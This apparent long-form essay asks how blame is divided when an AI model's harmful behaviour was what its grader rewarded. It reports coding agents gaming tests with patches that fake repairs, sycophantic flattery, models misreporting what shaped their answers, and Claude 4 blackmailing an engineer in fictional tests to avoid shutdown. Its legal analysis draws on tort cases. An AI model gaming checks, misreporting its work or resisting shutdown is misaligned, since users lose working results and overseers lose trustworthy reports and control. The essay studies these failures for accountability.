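# Apportioning blame when an AI failure was the optimal response to its grader

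## How training can make a harmful behaviour the best response

Developers train AI models partly by scoring their outputs. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, such as a suite of software tests, human raters, user clicks, a second model, or a mix of these. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the developer intended it. A model can therefore learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the grader's designer did not intend. Most examples in the research literature have been benign, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Sometimes, though, the behaviour that scored best reaches the public and hurts someone. Responsibility is then hard to assign, because the model did what its training favoured, which was not what the people who set up the training wanted.

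On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more prone to *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour had discouraged sycophancy all along.

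That account mentions no injured person. Plaintiffs have since sued over chatbot conversations that they allege ended in deaths. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists about a dozen cases over harm from AI models, including one that First County Bank filed against OpenAI in December 2025. The complaint alleges that a chatbot confirmed a delusional user's belief that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. A complaint is only an allegation, however, and a terrible conversation does not by itself show that training rewarded the model for what it said.

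### From score to behaviour

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing until it reliably predicts the next fragment of text. At that stage, as Ramakrishnan explains, it can do nothing else. Developers use graders afterwards, chiefly in reinforcement learning. They give the model a prompt, have it write several responses and score each one. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many prompts.

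Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training run that used 1,568 prompts per round with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. In the basic method, the software subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts at a prompt from each attempt's score. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Every word in an attempt gets the same adjustment, so a dubious step in an above-average attempt becomes more likely along with the sound ones.

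Marklund and colleagues put the general problem in symbols. They write r* for what the designer really wants and r̂ for the *proxy reward*, the imperfect stand-in that the agent actually optimises. A very capable agent picks the policy π, its way of acting, that maximises

Σ ρ(o | π) · r̂(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, and ρ(o | π) is the chance that policy π leads to outcome o. The designer's real wishes, r*, appear nowhere in the expression. They matter only so far as r̂ reproduces them. Actual training falls short of this ideal, since it can strengthen only what the model happens to produce while sampling. In practice, then, the *optimal response* to a grader is the behaviour that scores highest among those the model can find in training.

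### Who makes each choice

People make decisions at every stage of this process, and often they are different people.

The *grader designer* is the person or firm that chooses what to score, how to weight the signals and what to penalise. OpenAI filled this role for the GPT-4o update, and admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

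A *data curator* supplies or selects the material the grader relies on, such as ratings, tasks, test environments or benchmarks. Many people can share this role. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi drew its coding tasks from public pull requests (changes that programmers propose to shared code), requests from its employees, public collections and licensed data vendors. ChatGPT users who clicked a thumbs-up in early 2025 were also supplying ratings to a grader, probably without thinking about it.

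Someone must then decide to release the model. Before the April 2025 launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The *deployer* makes the trained model available to others and sets its instructions, permissions and monitoring. Many of those instructions are in the system prompt, which the model receives before any user writes to it. Ramakrishnan notes that the model's developer usually provides a system prompt and often lets firms that build applications on the model change it. Finally, the user makes a request and decides what to do with the answer. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.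 The model itself is the remaining candidate for blame, and the most disputed.

### A coding agent that learns to satisfy its tests

An invented example shows how much depends on the grader designer's choice. A firm trains a coding agent to repair faulty software. The grader runs automated tests on each patch and gives it 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The agent makes two kinds of attempt. An honest repair tries to fix the fault, and it passes 60% of the time because some faults are hard. A test-only patch detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers without fixing the fault, and it passes 95% of the time.

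The expected scores are therefore 0.60 for an honest repair and 0.95 for a test-only patch. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts at a task, 8 of each kind. The average score is 0.775, so honest repairs score 0.175 below it on average and test-only patches 0.175 above. Over many rounds, training shifts the agent towards test-only patches. Both kinds score 1 when they pass, but training favours test-only patches because they fail less often. Later, a customer asks the agent to fix a payment system, and its patch passes every test but real payments fail to reach the right accounts.

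Now the firm adds a reviewer who catches half of the test-only patches, never flags an honest repair, and gives each caught patch −1 in place of its test score. The expected score of a test-only patch becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.025, well below that of an honest repair. Giving caught patches zero instead of −1 would still make honest repair the better choice.

| Grader | Honest repair | Test-only patch | Best response |
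|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.60 | 0.95 | Test-only patch |
| Tests, and half of test-only patches caught and scored 0 | 0.60 | 0.475 | Honest repair |
| Tests, and half of test-only patches caught and scored −1 | 0.60 | −0.025 | Honest repair |

The reviewer can miss most test-only patches and still make honest repair the better response. With a penalty score of −1, the reviewer needs to catch about 18% of them; with a score of zero, about 37%. The model, the tasks and the tests are the same in every row, and only the firm's decision about what to check and how heavily to punish it changes. Saying that the agent "only did what it was rewarded for" therefore points back to a human choice, though it does not yet settle whether that choice was careless.

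Real training runs behave in much the same way. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team examined how its coding agent passed its tests. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed only 41.47% of the time, so not every shortcut helped. The team then added a monitor that examined the agent's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for attempts that matched a known shortcut. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the monitor also decided what counted as a shortcut, so any trick it missed would have been counted as a legitimate pass.

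The invented reviewer is also simpler than any real one because its catch rate never changes. A model in training keeps finding new behaviour, and the Qwen Team had to keep adding patterns to its monitor as fresh shortcuts appeared. The team concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve. A grader designer is easier to excuse for missing a loophole that nobody had seen before, but a firm that knows such loopholes keep appearing has reason to keep looking for them.

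Code that passes its tests can still be dangerous. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that when Xiaomi trained models without an additional grader that compared the quality of patches, reviewers found the models increasingly hiding errors and relaxing validation checks in order to pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 examples from a public training dataset, all with patches that had passed their tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes, and further AI reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%; no person labelled the cases. One patch recognised the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. Another removed security checks from code that issues login tokens, so a model trained on it would be taught, in a small way, to remove such checks.

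### Cause, reproach and payment

"Who is to blame?" can mean at least three things in a case like that of the payment system.

The question of who is to blame can mean *who caused the harm*. Lawyers usually start by asking whether the injury would have happened without a given party's conduct, which is known as the but-for test. Nearly everyone involved meets this test. There would have been no bad patch if the customer had not asked for a repair, and the same goes for the conduct of the person who wrote the tests, the firm that trained the agent and the agent itself. Causation may still be hard to prove. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect plaintiffs to have trouble connecting a developer's actions to a model's behaviour and then to a particular injury, especially where several companies contributed to the system.

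It can also mean *who deserves reproach*, which depends on what each party knew or should have known, and on what it could have done. The customer caused the loss in the but-for sense but did nothing wrong. A grader designer who saw test-only patches in the training logs and did not change the scoring deserves much more reproach than one who first saw the trick after release.

The remaining sense is *who must pay*, which the law often deliberately separates from reproach. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that an employer may have to pay when an employee drives carelessly on company business, even if the employer did nothing careless. A shop or manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful it was, partly because a business can often bear or insure the loss better than the injured customer. The coding agent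 helped to cause the loss, but philosophers and lawyers dispute whether it can deserve reproach, and it has no money to pay for the loss.

### What the law asks

American courts rely mainly on three bodies of rules from tort law, the law of remedies for wrongful injury. Judges in each state have largely made this law, so answers can differ between states.

*Negligence* is liability for foreseeable harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must ordinarily show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law recognises. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

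*Product liability* depends mainly on whether the product was defective when it left the seller and whether the defect caused the injury, rather than on the defendant's conduct. For a trained model, the most likely complaint is a *design defect*, a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when the maker builds it exactly as planned. Plaintiffs often try to prove one by pointing to a *reasonable alternative design*, a feasible design that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. In the coding example, they might point to the reviewer. Most courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

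When more than one party is responsible for the same harm, *comparative fault* divides responsibility among them by percentage. The injured person can also be assigned a share for their own carelessness. A party's percentage does not always determine what it pays, because under *joint and several liability* the victim may collect the whole award from any one liable party, who can then seek contribution from the others.

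### The order of work

Anyone dividing the blame should begin with what the grader rewarded. If the firm had had its reviewer in place from the start and the agent had still written the test-only patch, the scoring would have worked against the behaviour, and something else would have to explain it. The deployer's instructions might have pushed the agent to pass tests by any means, or the cause might have been *misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a behaviour under one set of conditions and carries it into others where the grader never rewarded it. The case against the grader's designer looks quite different in each situation.

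Once the reward is clear, the next step is to judge each party separately, by what it controlled and what it could have known at the time. Percentages come last, because a jury that starts with them has no basis for deciding whether the test author's share should be 10%.

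## Checking that the grader rewarded the behaviour

"It was only doing what it was trained to do" is a factual claim that an investigator can test. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example has delivered its test-only patch and the customer's payments have gone astray. At least five explanations fit that patch, and they suggest blaming different people.

### Five explanations for the same patch

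The grader may have rewarded the act itself, as the tests alone did in that example. If it did, investigators look at the grader's designer and at any data curator whose tests or ratings made the bad patch look good.

The grader may also have rewarded something similar, and the model misgeneralised. Perhaps the agent earned its scores on practice exercises where returning a fixed answer was acceptable, then did the same in a live payment system. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, whether or not that led to the coin. A designer in this position never rewarded the harmful act, so the complaint against them is that they trained the model too narrowly or tested it too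 little.

A model can also act on a false belief about its grader. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in also tried to pass a check that their grader did not run. Whoever left the misleading material where the model would read it shares some of the blame, but the developer is still responsible for a model that puts a supposed grader above the user's request.

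The agent may have been unable to repair the fault, even though an honest repair would have scored well. In that case, more of the blame tends to fall on whoever offered or used the agent for work that was beyond it.

Finally, a later instruction may have caused the act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in May 2025 led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In such a case, the person who wrote or approved the instruction has more to explain than the person who designed the grader.

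These explanations can overlap, and a single habit can have three of them at once.

### Rerunning the conversation

Some checks need no training records. The investigator can delete the suspect instruction, run the same request many times and count how often the behaviour returns. To test whether the model lacks the ability, the investigator can put the same problem in a neutral form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has signalled, and treat an error made without such a signal as a failure of competence.

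Asking the model why it acted is easier but much less reliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) used examples in which an input had demonstrably changed a model's answer. In 59% of the training examples of this kind, the model's closing statement said it had not relied on any such input. The reasoning that many models write before answering is better evidence, though imperfect. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's models sometimes wrote about cheating a test before they cheated, but also that such reasoning does not always match what produced the answer. Penalising a model for writing about reward hacking can teach it to hide the behaviour. Changing the input and seeing what happens is safer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this systematically, measuring the rate of each behaviour over 30 responses when building its evaluation data.

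An investigator can also keep the conversation fixed and change the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. If the previous version handles the payment request honestly under the same instructions and the new version does not, the cause is more likely to be something in the new version's training.

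This is harder for agents, because the files and services they used have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the missing tools. A judge model then compared real runs with simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, which is about chance.

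### Comparing scores

If the behaviour survives these checks, the next step is to score the harmful output and a harmless alternative to the same request with the original grader. A higher score for the harmful output is direct evidence of what the grader favoured. Shapira and colleagues distinguish two explanations for such a preference. Where the grader is supposed to check correctness directly, as software tests do, a preference for bad outputs means that someone specified the check wrongly. Where the grader is a *reward model*, trained on human preferences to predict which answer people would rate higher, a systematic preference reflects the people who gave the ratings, so some of the inquiry moves from the grader designer to the data curators.

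A single pair of scores proves little. The investigator may have written a harmless alternative that the model would never have produced, or the alternative may have scored badly because it was too long. The test also has to use requests that appeared in training, because only scores given during training can have shaped the model. Some graders also judge unfamiliar situations poorly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use Anthropic's preference model to pick out good training examples for ethical dilemmas. The preference model did worse than a second model told only to discard examples of bad conduct, and the paper concludes that the preference model was badly calibrated for that setting.

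A fuller version of the test samples many outputs and looks at which ones the grader ranks first. Shapira and colleagues give the mathematics for an idealised form of training that seeks high reward while staying close to the starting model:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(β · r) than the others. When β is small, this is approximately a comparison of average rewards. When β is large, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones.

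Average scores can hide what a grader rewards, as an invented case shows. One answer in five from the starting model flatters the user. Nine-tenths of the flattering answers score 0 and the rest score 3, for an average of 0.3, while every candid answer scores 0.5. Candid answers have the higher average, but flattering answers win more often as more answers are compared. If the highest-scoring answer is kept each time, it flatters the user about 8% of the time with 4 draws, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. An investigator who samples only four answers would usually miss the reward for flattery that a sample of 64 would usually reveal. The sample should therefore be at least as large as the number of attempts that training compared, and the investigator should report the whole spread of scores.

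### Following a habit through training

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a laboratory tracing a model's harmless habit to one reward signal. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The company later found that the words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

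The system prompt for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, and up to this point it could have been the whole explanation. OpenAI then compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI also tracked the rate of creature words during training. It rose with the Nerdy prompt and by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. So the instruction, the reward and misgeneralisation all contributed.

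A rising curve alone shows when a behaviour grew but not why, because many other things change over the same stretch of training. OpenAI's case is persuasive because the curve agreed with the score comparison.

The episode also shows that a behaviour can persist after the reward for it is gone. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate, and OpenAI found many goblins among the examples used for GPT-5.5. An investigator who examined only the rewards used on a model trained this way might find nothing wrong, even though the fault would lie partly with whoever selected the examples.

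### Retraining without the suspect signal

The most direct test is to retrain the model with one signal removed and everything else unchanged, which is an experimental version of the but-for test. OpenAI's published account contains no such run. The company both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a later fall in mentions of goblins could not show how much each step contributed. An earlier fall, in March 2026, followed the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality, so it is better evidence of the instruction's effect than of the reward's.

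Kutasov and colleagues say that, in a simple case, Anthropic's standard process is to train with and without the suspect environment. In their main example, they concluded that the rewards were not to blame. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The team considered three possible causes: training meant to shape the model's conduct had accidentally encouraged blackmail; other training had generalised badly; or safety training had left a gap, where the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, including science fiction about rogue AI. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the relevant safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail tests gave the model tools and a job to do.

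Their evidence for a gap is good. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Their evidence that rewards were not the source is thinner. Alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new documents, but those runs used a smaller model and only environments aimed at harmlessness. They show little about whether rewards for coding or other skills had encouraged ruthless behaviour.

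If the team is right, nobody rewarded blackmail, and the criticism of Anthropic is that it gave a model tools without enough safety training in using them. Because that criticism is about an omission, it needs a different kind of proof: evidence of what the company knew about how its models would be used.

Two retraining runs with the same recipe can come out differently, so comparing only one run on each side may mislead. Few people outside a large laboratory could pay for even one training run of a leading model, and a smaller model may not develop the same behaviour.

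### Testing for beliefs about the grader

None of these comparisons detects a false belief very well, because the real grader may have been blameless. Højmark and colleagues built a test for the general tendency, which they call *reward-seeking*: a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy reads that graders reward a certain style of code while the developer prefers the opposite style, and the other copy reads the reverse. The researchers then set both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculate

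grader gap = rate of the style when the grader is said to want it − rate when the developer is said to want it.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison with another authority matters because the model might adopt the style merely from having read about it so often.

In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. The method also picked out a model that the research group Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. That model's average gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they are better evidence about the pressure training exerts than about any released product. A large gap shows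 only a disposition. To link that disposition to a particular accident, the investigator still has to find the misleading cue in the transcript, remove it and rerun the request.

### Attributing behaviour to a stage of training

Since retraining is so expensive, researchers have looked for ways to estimate its result. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model's behaviour would have changed if the updates from one stage of its development had never happened. In symbols, the effect of stage S is

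τ_S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

where θ stands for the finished model's weights and γ measures its behaviour on input x. They use the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives a particular answer more probability. A positive τ_S means that the stage made that answer more likely.

The second term describes a model that nobody trained, so they estimate it. They start with the change that one update made to the weights and to the optimiser's momentum, a running record of recent updates. They carry it forward through every later update, using the curvature of the training loss to approximate how a small difference would grow or shrink. They then multiply what remains at the end by the sensitivity of the final behaviour to each weight. To score a training stage, they add up the results for all its updates. Most of the computation happens once, after which an investigator can score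 new examples with little compute.

To check the estimates, the team actually retrained small models with stages left out. On handwritten digits, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.946 with the retraining results, slightly above the 0.942 of an adapted older method. Harder tasks gave more varied results:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
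| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects across test examples. The estimated sizes can still be wrong, so the scores don't translate directly into shares of blame. The method did find useful targets. The blonde-hair model had partly learned to rely on gender, and retraining it without the two stages that scored highest for this reduced the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113.

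The estimate assumes that effects are small and additive, which becomes doubtful for current models. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error, but the bound grows with the square of the changes made by the stage and exponentially with the number of updates that follow. Late stages are therefore easier to judge than early ones, which helps here because reinforcement learning usually comes late. The full calculation uses matrices with twice as many rows and columns as the model has weights. For a billion weights, one matrix would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, so large models need further approximations, and the team leaves open whether these would work.

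Tracing a behaviour to a training stage is harder in reinforcement learning than it was in these experiments. The team's models learned from fixed sets of images and text, so leaving out one stage did not alter the data in the next. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the attempts that the grader scores, so leaving out an early stage would change the model's later attempts and the rewards it received. A stage may also combine dozens of signals, so finding the responsible stage does not show which grader was responsible.

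Later work traces behaviour to individual training examples, a method called training-data attribution. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies it to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. The method could help to separate one data curator's contribution from another's.

### Records an investigator needs

All of these tests depend on what the developer kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs of an agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool use, together with the exact version of the model and its settings. For each new version they also want a change log covering the training data, feedback and learning methods used. An inquiry into rewards needs some further records:

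- a working copy of every version of the grader, including the instructions given to human raters or to models acting as judges
- the weight of each signal and the dates on which anyone changed it
- reward logs with a separate score from each signal for each attempt, because a total hides which signal did the work
- transcripts of the attempts themselves, including those that scored badly
- checkpoints saved at regular intervals, and the optimiser's records if anyone is to attribute behaviour to stages

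If an injured person complains after six months, the decisive conversation may no longer exist unless they saved it. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing.

Outsiders also have trouble getting the evidence that does exist. Public incident databases rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, and companies have little incentive to publish findings that make them look bad. European disclosure rules may help some claimants. Ezell and colleagues suggest that when the harm is serious enough, investigators should get secure access to the same version of the model, in the same environment, as in the incident.

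### How the inquiry goes wrong

Causes look more obvious in hindsight. Williams and colleagues studied "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They found in retrospect that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. But they already knew the behaviour existed, and they call this limited evidence. When they forecast the rate for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcome, they put it at 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, even though they had the model, the data and a known problem to look for.

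An investigator can guard against this by writing down the suspected signals and the planned comparisons before opening the logs. Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, but after seeing the results they found an error in one of their baselines. They corrected it and warned readers not to treat the new comparison as confirmatory, although it was statistically significant. It also helps to score some unrelated behaviours, because any grader will favour a few odd things by chance, and an investigator who starts from the harm will tend to find one of them.

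Another mistake is to blame a single signal when several acted together, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update. Suppose harmful answers occur 5% of the time before two changes, 7% with only the first, 8% with only the second and 40% with both. Removing the first change from the finished model lowers the rate by 32 points, and removing the second lowers it by 33. These effects add up to 65 points, although the rate rose by only 35. Each change passes the but-for test, yet neither raises the rate much alone. Training a model with each of the four combinations reveals this interaction, but ten changes would require 1,024 runs. A method that adds up separate effects, as Zhang and colleagues' does, will tend to miss the interaction.

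People are also too quick to call a behaviour "optimal", since training can reinforce an answer that doesn't get the highest possible score. In the basic training method described earlier, if the attempts at a prompt score 0.5 on average, a harmful answer that scores 0.6 becomes more common, even if a harmless answer the model never tried would have scored 0.9.

Investigators can test whether the harmful answer was optimal by sampling many more answers from a checkpoint saved at the time and scoring them. If a harmless answer scores higher, the harmful one was only good enough to be rewarded. The designer can then fairly say that the grader scored safe conduct higher, though the injured person can reply with equal fairness that training still rewarded the harmful act. If only a human expert can write the better answer, more of the explanation lies with the model's lack of ability and with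 whoever decided it was ready for the job.

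## Testing the grader's designer for negligence

If a grader rewarded a harmful act, its designer helped to cause the harm, but that alone does not make the designer negligent. The injured person must prove a duty of care, a careless choice of scoring rule, causation and foreseeable harm. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have only started to hear tort claims about models like ChatGPT. They have more experience with businesses that offered people rewards and then denied responsibility for what those people did to earn them.

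### Reward schemes that courts have judged

In July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ, which already had 48% of the area's teenage audience, ran a contest to attract more listeners. A disc jockey known as The Real Don Steele drove around in a conspicuous red car while the station broadcast where he was heading. The first person to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won a cash prize. One announcement offered $25. Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, both arrived too late at one stop and separately followed Steele towards the next. They competed for position at up to 80 miles an hour. When Steele left the freeway, one of them forced another car onto the centre divider, where it overturned, killing the driver. Sentner stopped to tell a police officer about the crash, then drove on, found Steele and collected a prize.

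The driver's widow and children sued. Sentner settled before trial, and a jury returned a $300,000 verdict against Baime and the station's owner, RKO General. RKO appealed, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict. Justice Mosk (1975), in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.*, rejected the argument that the station could not have foreseen a crash because its contests had never injured anyone before. On that reasoning, the first victim of any danger could never recover damages. Steele had testified that he noticed cars following him from stop to stop. Mosk added that KHJ could have entertained its listeners and sold advertising with a contest that did not endanger other motorists.

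The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, so another jury might have been free to decide the other way. Mosk also distinguished the contest from a shop's "while-they-last" sale. Customers may hurry to such a sale, but scarcity makes their haste unavoidable, whereas KHJ deliberately created a chase. A grader's designer would prefer the comparison with the shop and would argue that some gaming comes with any useful training. The injured person would ask whether the designer, like KHJ, had a safer format available.

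In *Lemmon v. Snap*, it was unclear whether the dangerous behaviour earned any reward. On 28 May 2017, three young men aged 17 to 20 drove along a Wisconsin road at up to 123 miles an hour and died when their car hit a tree. Minutes before the crash, a passenger had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. Snapchat also awarded trophies and other recognition without telling users how to earn them. The parents of two of the victims alleged that many users suspected they would earn a reward for recording 100 miles an hour. They also alleged that Snap, which makes the app, knew or should have known this from news articles, an online petition, at least three accidents and another lawsuit. Snap had warned users against using the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings had not worked.

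A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal law that generally stops plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Judge Wardlaw (2021) reasoned that the parents were suing over Snap's own design, in which the reward system and the filter allegedly worked together to encourage speeding, and that Snap could have made the product safer without altering users' posts.

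The case went back to the trial judge, who on 31 March 2022 refused to dismiss it for lack of causation. The judge reasoned that a user who wanted an unknown trophy would plausibly drive faster, because speed was the only thing the filter recorded, according to a commentary on the ruling, *Does Snapchat’s Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?* The judge also thought the filter would encourage reckless driving even without trophies. Both courts took the parents' allegations as true, so neither found that Snap had been careless. Snap had withdrawn the filter in 2021 while denying that it had contributed to any deaths, according to Jalopnik's *Snapchat's Speed Filter Removed*.

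In December 1993, a St. Louis County jury awarded Jean Kinder $750,000 in actual damages and $78 million in punitive damages over a 1989 collision with a Domino's Pizza driver. Kinder blamed the collision on the company's guarantee of delivery within 30 minutes, which it had offered since 1984. Domino's dropped the guarantee four days after the verdict. The Los Angeles Times, in *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*, reported that the company required defensive driving classes, and a driver in California said it dismissed anyone who got a single moving violation at work. Domino's therefore lost even though it penalised bad driving. The verdict is weak authority, however, because each driver testified that the other had run a red light, and Kinder later settled for "far less", according to the Deseret News, before any appeal court could review the award.

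### What changes when a model is the actor

The trial judge in *Weirum* told the jury that anyone who undertakes to direct another person's actions must do so with due care. KHJ had only limited influence over its listeners, all of whom could have turned off the radio. A teenager who heard about the prize could still weigh it against the risk of killing someone. Training has a deeper influence because it changes the model itself, and the grader helps shape how the model weighs rewards against risks. If a business can be liable for tempting people who were free to refuse, a designer who helped shape the model's choices has a weaker excuse.

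Models are harder to predict than teenagers, though, and a designer can fairly say that the tricks they use to pass a test are less obvious than a car chase. Jurors need no expert to tell them what young drivers might do for money and airtime, but they would probably not have guessed that a software patch could recognise a test's random seeds and return stored answers, as one did in the dataset that Rajan examined.

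On the other hand, a model makes thousands of attempts in training before any customer relies on it, while KHJ's contestants were driving on public roads from the start. The designer can read some of those attempts, change the scoring and run the training again. A firm that never reads any of them gives up an opportunity that KHJ did not have.

Another difference is that KHJ's prize was still on offer when the car overturned, whereas training has usually ended by the time a model reaches its users. The injured person therefore has to show that the rewarded habit persisted in ordinary use, with the kinds of evidence described in the previous section. *Lemmon* is closer to the case of a model that acts on a mistaken belief about its grader. The parents argued that Snap had left users guessing about its rewards and knew what many of them had guessed. They did not need to identify a real trophy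 for speeding.

### Duty and the kind of loss

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that defendants seldom contest duty, because modern courts recognise a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. RKO did contest it, relying on the rule that people need not control the conduct of third parties unless they have a special relationship with them. Mosk answered that this rule protects those who fail to step in, whereas KHJ had created the danger. Choosing a scoring rule is also a positive act, so a court would probably reject the same argument from the grader's designer.

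The Georgia Supreme Court took a similar view in another Speed Filter case. A lower court had found that Snap owed no duty to people injured by someone else's deliberate misuse of the app. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that manufacturers must take reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks when choosing between designs, according to the legal database Justia.

A claim can still fail because of the kind of loss involved. Courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage, but they often dismiss claims for purely financial loss and leave the parties to their contract. The test-only patch in the invented example misdirected payments but injured nobody. The customer would probably have to rely on its contract with the firm, and people who never received their money might have no negligence claim, however careless the scoring was. If the same agent had faked a repair to a hospital's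 infusion pump and injured a patient, this obstacle would not apply.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as a sales agent that defrauds a consumer. The test-only patch might be covered if the agent told the customer that it had fixed the fault, because a programmer who knowingly made that false claim could be committing fraud. An honest but faulty repair would not be covered. Courts would have to extend existing law to do this.

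### Breach and the price of one more test

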